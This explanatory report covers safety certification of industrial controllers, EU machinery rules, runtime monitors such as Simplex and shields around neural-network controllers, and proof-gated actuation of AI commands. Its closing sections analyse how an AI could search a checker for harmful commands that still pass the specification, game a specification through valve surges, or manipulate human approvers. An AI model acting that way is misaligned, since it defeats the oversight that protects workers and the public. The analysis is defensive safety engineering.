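The conditions for the Siemens controllers are spread over many documents. Effenberger refers users to eleven manuals and data sheets, one of which contains the failure probabilities. A separate chapter of the report sets further conditions for application, commissioning and operation. Siemens sells other modules for the same system that TÜV SÜD classes only as "interference-free", which means they can't disturb the safety functions, but engineers may not use them to process safety signals.

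Outsiders can read Effenberger's 21-page report, but TÜV SÜD doesn't have to publish the two technical reports behind it, so a buyer's engineer may be unable to check the failure analysis row by row.

Some conditions affect which way a device fails. For one of its electric valve actuators, Rotork specifies that the open, close and emergency-shutdown signals must stay on while the valve is moving. If a signal is lost, the actuator stops where it is. An engineer used to spring-closed valves might expect a cut cable to close this one too, and so design an unsafe shutdown even though the actuator was properly assessed.

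Certificates also state a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. This is the assessors' confidence that the development process kept out design and software errors, provided users follow the safety manual. SIL 3 requires SC 3. Systematic capability is a judgement about methods, so it is also open to the objection that nobody has shown how such methods relate to failure rates.

Assessors can give the same rating to a company rather than a product. exida (2022) certified the functional safety management of a Pepperl+Fuchs product group as "SC 3 (SIL 3 Capable)" under parts 1 and 2 of IEC 61508. The certification does not cover part 3, on software. TÜV Rheinland (2025) warns in a similar certificate, published by the equipment maker Phoenix Contact, that the certificate does not imply approval of any particular product. A buyer who notices only "SIL 3" in a brochure could easily mistake a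 company's rating for a product's.

### How SIL 3 parts make a SIL 2 function

Suppose a plant buys a transmitter, a controller and a shutdown valve, each with a certificate for SIL 3. The function fails if any of the three fails, so their PFDs add up. (The figures are invented and assume a complete test every year.)

| Part | PFD | Level on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
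| Controller | 0.00015 | SIL 3 |
| Shutdown valve | 0.0008 | SIL 3 |
| **Whole function** | **0.00135** | **SIL 2** |

The total also depends on decisions the certifier doesn't make. If the plant tests the valve only every three years, the valve's PFD triples to 0.0024 and the total rises to about 0.003. A second valve could lower the total, but common-cause failures limit the reduction. The plant also has to meet the standard's rules on redundancy and systematic capability. With a valve rated only SC 2 and no second channel, the function would stay at SIL 2 however low its PFD.

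Field conditions can make a larger difference. At the failure rate SINTEF found for offshore shutdown valves, the valve alone would have a PFD of about 0.010, and the whole function would reach only SIL 1.

### Voluntary certificates, notified bodies and the CE mark

TÜV SÜD notes on the Pilz certificate that it tested the product "on a voluntary basis". People often confuse this voluntary testing with what European law requires.

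| | Voluntary certificate | Notified-body assessment | Manufacturer's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes responsibility for it | A certification company | A body that an EU state has authorised for the task | The manufacturer |
| When it is needed | When customers ask for it | When the law requires it for that kind of product | For every machine sold in the EU |
| What it covers | The standards named on the certificate | The legal health and safety requirements | The same legal requirements |
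| Visible sign | The certifier's mark | The body's number after the CE mark | The CE mark |

A CE mark without a notified body's identification number means that the manufacturer itself has vouched for the machine. exida points out that a company doesn't need to be a notified body to certify products to IEC 61508, because the standard isn't tied to any particular European directive.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It divides products into three groups.

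| Group | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle lifts, safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B | Hand-loaded presses, devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if suitable standards cover every relevant requirement and it follows them, otherwise a notified body |
| Everything else | Most industrial robots | The manufacturer |

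A safety PLC is a logic unit, so its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body if the PLC fully follows suitable harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. Many manufacturers still buy a voluntary certificate because customers expect one.

### Safety components that learn

Part A lists six categories, two of which concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body has to assess only that system. The European Union reserves Part A for products with a serious potential risk where, for example, suitable standards are missing or people don't yet know how to assess the risk reliably.

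The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. Most trained models stop learning before the manufacturer sells them, so a camera system that recognises people may behave the same way throughout its service life. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that such a system is still self-evolving, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. A narrower reading would cover only components that continue to change in use.

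The choice of reading may matter less for the camera system, because devices that detect people are in Part B and a notified body has to assess them anyway unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. It matters more for safety components in neither list. For example, if a frozen model controlled an extraction system for dangerous fumes, the broad reading would require a notified body, while the narrow one would leave the assessment to the manufacturer.

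A proof checker that approves or rejects an AI system's commands would probably count as a logic unit, as long as the checker itself doesn't learn. Its manufacturer could then avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards covered every relevant aspect of the checker.

Industry groups objected to the new rules before they applied. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) warns that companies and authorities may interpret some of the provisions differently. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the groups wanted at least 24 more months before the AI provisions applied.

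### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force on 27 July 2026. It amends three articles of the Machinery Regulation, but not the list in Annex I or the article on assessment. A notified body still has to assess every self-evolving safety component, and this requirement still takes effect on 20 January 2027.

Without the change, a safety component that used AI would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable requirements for high-risk products. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery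 rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without binding AI-specific rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensor, the training data or the model was at fault.

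Moving machinery out of the AI Act accounts for little of the delay, because the omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date in August 2028. In the meantime, the general requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply, including a duty to assess hazards from the intended evolution of a learning system. It is less certain whether those requirements would secure the records that the forklift driver needs.

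The article also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The omnibus ties the AI Act's definition to the provider's stated purpose and leaves out systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. An emergency brake meant to prevent injuries should still qualify, but a supplier could be tempted to market it as driver assistance. The notified-body rule uses the Machinery Regulation's own definition, which this change doesn't affect.

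### Failure rates and the client's money

A certificate is useful only if its claims hold up in service. Ottermo and colleagues found that certified failure rates often don't match operating data, partly because the certified rates leave out faults from installation and use. This doesn't show that the assessors were careless. A better test of certification would compare certified and uncertified valves of the same size, on the same duty and with the same maintenance.

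The source of the failure rates matters too. For the assessment of its actuator, Rotork supplied rates from handbooks and field data. exida says it calculates rates from its own component databases, which it has checked against more than ten billion hours of operation. It doesn't accept a study of warranty returns as the only evidence, because such studies tend to greatly underestimate failure rates. Operators may throw away a failed device or repair it themselves, so the manufacturer never counts the failure.

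The larger worry is that certifiers depend on the companies they judge. A certifier that refuses a certificate may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, while the people a bad controller would injure have no say in the choice of certifier. The relationships can be long. Effenberger (2019) also wrote TÜV SÜD's report on a second Siemens safety system. The revision history of the first report includes a "correction after Siemens review", so the client could comment on the text. That isn't evidence of pressure, because a manufacturer is well placed to spot factual mistakes.

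Certifiers can reply that accreditation bodies audit them and that their business depends on buyers trusting the certificates. exida stresses that its owners are independent investors, partners and employees. It also stresses that each of its projects includes a safety case, a document that lists every requirement of the standard and argues how the product meets it. There are also practical reasons to let the manufacturer pay. The assessors need its source code and circuit diagrams, and one assessment can serve all its customers, who would otherwise each have to commission one.

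Independent assessors sometimes deliver unwelcome findings. In Hong Kong, one warned the railway operator twice about the signalling software before the test collision. But exida's account of its own methods is also marketing, and accreditation mainly shows that a certifier has sound procedures. Publishing the technical reports and the field failures of certified products would let outsiders judge the results.

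### The Brumadinho lawsuit

If being paid by clients makes certifiers more lenient, the threat of damages could make them stricter. A case against TÜV SÜD shows how slowly this can work, although it concerns a dam, not functional safety.

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at a Vale mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports 272 deaths, including two unborn children. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier. Vale needed such a declaration twice a year to keep operating the dam.

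In a Munich court, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are claiming more than €600 million. They argue that refusing certification would have led to warnings and evacuations. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), they cite internal documents from May 2018 in which employees warned that the certifying company could lose contracts with Vale if it refused. If the court accepts that reading, the case would be direct evidence of the conflict of interest that critics fear.

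Part of the dispute is technical. Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) reports that the subsidiary based its certification on a safety factor of 1.09, and that a court-appointed expert will assess whether this was enough. A safety factor is a structure's strength divided by the load on it. At 1.09, the dam would fail if its real strength were about 8 per cent lower than calculated.

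TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the subsidiary followed Brazilian rules, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. It also says that nobody has conclusively shown a causal link between the certification and the collapse, and that the German parent company took no part in issuing the declarations.

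The court began hearing three TÜV SÜD engineers in December 2026 and is not expected to rule before 2027. Shortly before those hearings, the human rights organisation ECCHR noted in its press release *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that Munich prosecutors had still not brought charges. Folhapress reports that the criminal case could lapse under a ten-year limit. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

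Victims of a faulty safety controller could find it even harder to hold a certifier liable, because a product certifier may never see the plant where the controller is installed, whereas TÜV SÜD's subsidiary assessed one particular dam. Other companies choose the sensors, write the application program and maintain the valves, and any of them could have caused the accident. Some assessment schemes also limit liability in advance. For example, anyone who uses the 61508 Association's (2024) template for assessing safety PLC software accepts the scheme's liability disclaimer. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer assumes responsibility for compliance when it draws up its declaration, even if a notified body has examined the product.

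## Safety controllers around machine-learned controllers

A certifier can review a safety PLC's program line by line, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and its individual parts have no specification. Engineers therefore often leave the network uncertified and put a simpler safety controller around it. The network proposes an action, a monitor checks the action against fixed limits, and a fallback controller takes over if the check fails.

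### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, describe it as two controllers running in parallel, one built for performance and the other simple enough to verify. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. Each cycle then runs as follows:

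1. The monitor reads the machine's position and speed.
2. It predicts the machine's state at the end of the cycle if the proposed command goes ahead.
3. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command passes.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well inside the region again.

Suppose a driverless vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. (The numbers are invented.) Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow it by 4 m/s². To stop from its present speed, it needs

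10 × 0.3 + 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 15.5 metres

Because the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, it must also account for the effect of the command it is about to approve. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle will travel 1.0 metre before the next check and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 16.1 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore approve the command only if the obstacle is at least 17.1 metres away. A monitor that checked only the present state would approve it at 15.6 metres, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s despite full braking.

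The result also depends on the assumed deceleration. If a wet road halves it, a vehicle that the monitor allowed to accelerate at 17.1 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 7 metres per second.

### Simplex on a pendulum and a mobile robot

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the method on a real inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Their monitor combines two angles and two speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recovery region. The simple controller takes over from the network when the index reaches 1 and hands back control when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. After a strong push, the simple controller restored balance and the network resumed control.

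The network had only 769 parameters and ran under Linux, isolated from the safety software on the same chip. The monitor also takes over if Linux fails to deliver a fresh command. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent below the 4-millisecond limit, and a longer test might produce a slower one.

The monitor checked the pendulum's present state but not its predicted state. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because time was short and their estimate of the recovery region was cautious. They never saw this cause a failure, but they advise other designers to consider the predicted state.

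A cautious recovery region makes the simple controller take over more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* with a design that calculates the region for the current situation and selects among several fallback controllers. They tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it maintained safety when they injected faults.

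### Safety shields

A safety shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones. At 17.0 metres from the obstacle, a shield would reject the acceleration but allow the vehicle to hold its speed for another cycle, because that requires only 16.5 metres.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the network a second chance. If its first action fails the check, the safety layer sends back the limits and requests another. If that fails too, the safety layer brakes. Their proof that only safe actions get through has three main assumptions:

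- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The vehicle starts in a state from which a safe action exists.
- That action always leads to another such state.

The last assumption fails if a lorry pulls out a few metres ahead, because a collision may then be unavoidable. Bansal and colleagues therefore assume that obstacles are stationary, though the guarantee also holds if they are moving away.

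A series of safe actions can still leave a vehicle stuck. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving monitors mainly check for local dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its route.

### How the monitor detects an obstacle

All these calculations assume that the monitor has an accurate distance to the obstacle. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a driverless car can't be simple enough to verify while also preventing collisions and avoiding needless braking. In snow, a monitor that reacts to every nearby laser reflection will brake for snowflakes, while one that filters out scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle.

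The safety layer in Bansal and colleagues' design uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, an obstacle 30 metres away must be at least half a metre tall for detection to be guaranteed. To stop within 30 metres, a vehicle with the brakes described above must stay just under 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. At that speed, it is not guaranteed to stop for a shorter obstacle.

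An earlier version of this design also braked for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. In the new version, the safety layer uses the lane boundaries that the network detects to brake only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Bansal and colleagues permit this because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs. But both come from the same trained model and sensors, so glare, for example, could affect both. If the network missed an obstacle and also misplaced the lane boundary, the safety layer might ignore the obstacle.

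Bansal and colleagues calculate that if each fault has a 50 per cent chance of affecting the next stage (an invented figure), the car behaves unsafely in 50 per cent of such double faults with the earlier version, 62.5 per cent with the new one and 75 per cent with no safety layer. They exclude double faults from their guarantee because, they argue, faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. They tested the two directions of communication in separate simulators, so the complete design has not yet run as one system.

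### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller should support each command with a certificate, which a small trusted monitor checks. The certificate contains the proposed action, readings digitally signed by the sensors and, if needed, an interpretation of those readings. The controller can choose which readings to submit but can't alter them.

To continue ahead, for example, the controller submits laser points from the road in front. Each point shows that light travelled unobstructed from the scanner to that spot. The controller leaves out reflections from snowflakes, and the monitor checks three things:

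- No point is closer than the stopping distance.
- The points extend to the edges of the lane's cross-section.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and leaves out the branch's points, the remaining points have a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise snow itself. Jackson and colleagues confirmed this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches.

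The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, but 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The monitor was still short enough for the team to prove correct by hand. A solver confirmed, for up to 100 points, that a valid certificate rules out any obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. However, a thin pole could fit between the points, and the proof depends on the scanner and brakes working.

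### Shields and certificates for AI-based trains

A driverless train in a railway yard has to recognise signals designed for human eyes. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) built a checker for three German shunting signs, one of which means "stop". All three contain two similar shapes and differ mainly in the angle of those shapes. A neural network finds and classifies a sign, and the checker uses conventional image processing to measure the shapes and their angle.

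Three sizes of network were tested on 28,283 generated images. With the smallest, the checker cut false detections from 4,597 to 2 but also rejected 15 per cent of correct detections. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, so speed was not an obstacle. The images came from a small set of signs pasted onto railway scenes, and the checker's program was still an unverified prototype.

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected the network and the checker to a mathematical model of a train in a shunting yard. They had verified the steering logic with the B method on the assumption that the train recognised everything correctly. They added a shield that uses a map of the signals to ignore any detected in the wrong place and to stop the train if the network detects none where the map shows one. They ran 500 simulations of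 each combination.

| Shield | Checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes, except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without either safeguard, the train stayed safe only because it soon stopped for a nonexistent signal. The shield got it moving, but adding the full checker raised the share of dangerous runs from 17 to 37 per cent. In some runs, the network correctly detected a "proceed" signal, which met the shield's condition, and the signal then changed to "stop". The network correctly detected the change, but the checker rejected the detection and the train ran past the signal.

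The checker keeps a train stationary when it rejects a "proceed" signal, but removes the trigger for braking when it rejects a "stop" signal. Exempting stop signals from the check restored the safe share to 80.4 per cent. The remaining difference from 82.8 per cent could be due to chance, so the checker added no measurable safety benefit beyond the shield.

The results may partly reflect a weak network, which produced many false stop signals. The simulation also used video images chosen to match the model's state, not real train journeys. The proof of the steering logic remains valid, but it doesn't cover the missed signals that made the train unsafe.

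### A controller for free-track detection

Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, describes a design in which a neural network proposes the path of the track ahead and a controller developed with the B method checks the proposal. The train stops if evidence is missing. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same project, which Lecomte's company, CLEARSY, carried out for the International Union of Railways.

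The controller searches a second camera's image for rails along both sides of the proposed path. It then checks whether the lines it finds could be parallel rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with plausible curves and slopes. If so, it calculates how far the visible track extends. Otherwise, it reports a free distance of zero.

The team trained the network on 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. If the controller works correctly, the other 10 per cent should cause unnecessary stops, not collisions. The main safety property is that the reported distance is always shorter than the actual free distance. The team divides this property into claims about the geometry, the program and the hardware, plus the claim that a path the controller accepts really is free track.

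That last claim is the hardest to justify. Henon argues that only free track can look like two parallel lines at that spacing. But the controller searches for rails only along the proposed lines, so it might still find both rails when an object is between them. A neighbouring track could also have the right geometry, and Henon acknowledges that multiple tracks need further treatment. The design is a proof of concept, and Lecomte doesn't address the full certification process.

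### What the standards require of AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

According to IEC, Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 clarifies its scope on "'artificial Intelligence' (software technology class)". Part 4 adds definitions of these classes, which determine whether a network also needs the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series or falls outside the software scope. The designer of a Simplex system can avoid this question by treating the network as ordinary control and claiming a SIL only for the monitor, the fallback controller and the equipment they rely on.

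This route doesn't help if the safety function itself has to recognise people. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that has developed AI-based person detection for industry, finds that the available safety standards contain no explicit methods for machine learning. Railway software has a similar problem. Henon explains that each part of it must match a detailed specification, which a trained network doesn't have.

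### Whether learned components belong in the safety function

The main argument for keeping machine-learned components out of the safety controller is that engineers then have to verify only the simple part. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) makes this argument for the free-track design, in which safety depends solely on the controller. Many hazards can also be detected without machine learning. For a light rail shuttle, CLEARSY has developed a radar that compares a section of track with a reference image and reports the section as free or occupied (CLEARSY, 2026).

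A network outside the safety function still affects the safety calculation. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* raises the possibility that further training of the network makes a monitor less effective. Suppose a vehicle's network makes 100 dangerous errors in a test and the monitor catches 90. After more training, the network makes only 20, but these are unusual and the monitor catches 12. The vehicle is safer, with 8 uncaught errors instead of 10, but the monitor's success rate has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. A designer who multiplied the new error count by the old 10 per cent miss rate would expect only 2 uncaught errors.

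The argument for admitting learned components is strongest when the machine's safety depends on what an object is. A light curtain can protect a press because the press should stop whenever anything breaks the beam. A mobile robot in a busy warehouse can't stop for every box, and workers would soon bypass a safeguard that forced it to. Certified control helps only if the learned component's answer is easier to check than to find. Laser points can show that a space is empty, but no comparably simple evidence shows that an object is a box and not a crouching person.

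A reasonable compromise is to let a learned detector trigger additional stops but never cancel one triggered by a simple sensor. If stopping is safe, the detector's mistakes can then reduce production but can't weaken the existing protection. This is not enough for the warehouse robot, which relies on the detector to determine when it can keep moving near a box. Testers would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses no more than one person in 10,000, and they would have to start again after retraining the network.

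## Requiring a proof before an AI system's command is carried out

Proof-gated actuation would let an untrusted AI system command machinery as long as a trusted checker accepts a proof that each command is safe. The AI system can be arbitrarily large and opaque because the protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system.

### The proposals

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provable contracts", which are secure hardware devices that check an action against a formal specification before it happens. A contract could control a drone, a robot or a machine that makes DNA. "Meta-contracts" would control changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote. The AI may write programs and proofs but never the proof checker. A checker can be short, such as the one for the mathematical language Metamath, which takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and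 Omohundro want designs that stay safe even against a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can think as well as people across most subjects.

In *Regulating AGI*, a later essay, Omohundro says the gate should carry out an action if and only if the accompanying proof is valid. Omohundro would have people write the rules rather than approve each action, because they are too slow and an AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them.

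Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to a broader framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

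The guarantee needn't be absolute. It can also be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

Engineers can also complete the proof before a system enters service, as railways do. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The AI succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These results are for software, so they don't indicate how often an AI could prove a physical command safe.

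### One command through the gate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system controls the filling of a tank that holds 10 cubic metres. Under the specification, the contents must never exceed 9 cubic metres. The world model has three statements: water flows in at no more than 0.05 cubic metres per second, the inlet valve closes within 4 seconds, and the level reading is accurate to within 0.2 cubic metres. The level reading is 5.5 cubic metres, and the AI proposes to open the valve for 60 seconds.

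1. The AI sends the command with a proof that the tank will contain at most 5.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 × (60 + 4) = 8.9 cubic metres.
2. The checker reads the level directly from the sensor. If the AI supplied the reading, it could claim that the tank was nearly empty.
3. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the reading and the world model, and that the conclusion meets the specification.
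4. If the proof is valid, the gate opens the valve and uses its own timer to close it after 60 seconds. Otherwise the valve stays shut.

A request for 70 seconds would fail, because the same calculation gives 9.4 cubic metres.

A valid proof can go out of date. If the AI sends the 60-second command twice and the gate checks both against the same reading of 5.5, both pass, but together they could add 6 cubic metres and overflow the tank. The gate therefore has to wait for one command to finish before it checks the next, and take a new reading each time.

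The world model can also go out of date. If maintenance staff fit a pump that delivers 0.07 cubic metres per second and nobody updates the model, the checker still accepts the 60-second command. The contents could then reach 10.18 cubic metres, and the tank would overflow despite a valid proof.

An ordinary level switch that cuts power to the valve at 9 cubic metres would prevent this. With the new pump, another 0.28 cubic metres would flow in while the valve closed, so even with the largest reading error, the contents would stay below 9.5 cubic metres. So a plant that adds a proof gate would do well to keep the switch.

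### How a proof gate differs from an industrial interlock

| | Industrial interlock | Proof gate for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Usually stopped or without power | Depends on the machine and what it is doing |
| Specification | A few conditions on measured signals | Every outcome that the gate has to prevent |
| World model | Small and mostly implicit, such as an assumed stopping time | Explicit, and able to predict the effect of each command |
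| Demands | From one in several years to hundreds per shift, usually predictable | As often as the AI proposes something dangerous, which may be hard to predict |
| Proposer | A control system that doesn't look for gaps in the rules | An AI system that may search for them |

Refusing a command to fill a tank is harmless, but refusing a steering command in a moving car can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about switching off a self-driving car's controller, and call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, as the simple controller does in the Simplex architecture. Protection against tampering can cause a similar problem. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its cryptographic keys or disables itself when it detects an intruder, but acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this to stop the equipment from working.

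The tank's specification fits on one line, but a household robot's would have to define harm to the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that specifications get harder to write as an AI's tasks become more open-ended. They note that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole vehicle even when they can't specify what counts as correct object recognition. AI can help turn ordinary text into formal rules, but Omohundro reports that the formal version is typically 4 to 10 times as long. A 50-page safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages of formal text, and someone would have to check that it still meant the same thing.

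Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. A model for a mobile robot might assume that a person can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, and a proof would then have to cover every path the person could take. The more behaviour the model allows, the fewer commands the AI can prove safe, so in a crowded corridor the robot might never get permission to move.

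### The dispute over world models

Critics doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for the most ambitious uses. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that the three-part framework only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather work out directly what could go wrong. The talk's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the speaker estimates that such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

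Even a computer can depart from its model. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes the "rowhammer" attack on memory chips. A program that rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell can disturb the protected cell electrically and change its contents. A proof that the program never writes to that cell would hold for the circuit diagram, but the cell could still change on the real chip. Omohundro would have the AI also prove that its code avoids the access patterns that cause this. That deals with rowhammer, but nobody could have written such a rule before someone discovered the effect.

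Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the general objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that someone has proved safe will stay safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose each command is one step, the AI sends 1,000 a day, and ε is one in a million. After a year, the guaranteed probability is only 0.69. The true probability could be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof can't establish that.

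They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the model down, but doing so doesn't make the assumptions more accurate, and a level switch relies on far fewer of them.

Their boldest reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only needs to predict how one plan will unfold well enough for it to work, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

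Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that proof is the only path to safely controlled AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AGI may well find. This follows if the axioms describe the system completely. But if the tank's world model set no limit on the inflow, no proof of safety would exist, although a tank with a small pump might never overflow. An AI's failure to find a proof is even weaker evidence of danger, since a proof may exist but be hard to find.

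A much simpler device could test part of the dispute. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest designing a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. A commenter who had declined to co-author the 2024 framework paper offered to bet up to $10,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried to design one, or the attempt would have failed. One of that paper's co-authors wanted to accept. The lock is a useful test because its purpose is easy to state, but the proof has to cover every tool a lock-picker might use and every small manufacturing error.

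The same commenter supports research on formal verification but doesn't believe any of the proposed methods would guarantee safety. The commenter asks how a specification for a biology laboratory could block dangerous work without blocking legitimate research into the same hazards.

Designers can also change the equipment until a simple model of it is accurate, an option the critics don't discuss. For example, a narrow section of pipe could limit the tank's inflow to 0.05 cubic metres per second no matter which pump the staff fitted. This works for tanks and robot cells, but designers can't change the human body to make it easier to model.

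### Frequent demands and gaps in the specification

A demand on the gate is a dangerous command that it should refuse. Suppose the gate's hardware has a PFD of 10⁻³ with yearly tests. From PFD ≈ λτ/2, its rate of hidden failures is

λ = 2 × 10⁻³ ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or 0.002 per year. With one demand in ten years, the gate lets through 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. Multiplying the same PFD by hourly demands would give nearly nine accidents a year, which can't be right for hardware that fails only once in 500 years. The first dangerous command after a failure causes an accident, which exposes the fault, and somebody repairs the gate. The number of accidents therefore can't exceed the number of failures.

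If D is the number of demands per year and they arrive at random, the number of accidents per year is

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) ÷ (Dτ)]

with λ and τ in years. The part in square brackets is the probability that a dangerous command arrives before the next test finds the fault.

| Dangerous commands | Demands per year × PFD | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| One a year | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
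| One a month | 0.012 | 0.0018 |
| One an hour | 8.8 | 0.002 |

Going from one demand in ten years to one an hour multiplies the demands by 87,600 but the accidents by only about 20.

A gap in the specification has no such limit. Suppose one in a million of the commands the AI could send is harmful but meets the specification. An AI that sent 1,000 commands a day without looking for the gap would send one of these about once every 2.7 years. But if it had a copy of the checker, could test 1,000 candidates a second and could recognise the harmful ones, it would find one in about 17 minutes on average. If it then sent that command every hour, the gate would accept it 8,760 times a year.

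An AI can do this without being malicious. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for "harm" may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it. For example, an AI rewarded for filling the tank precisely might open and close the valve in very short bursts. The pressure surges could crack the pipe, but every command would meet the specification, which covers only the contents of the tank. Some AI systems or their users may also look for gaps deliberately, as the makers of Triton did with a safety controller.

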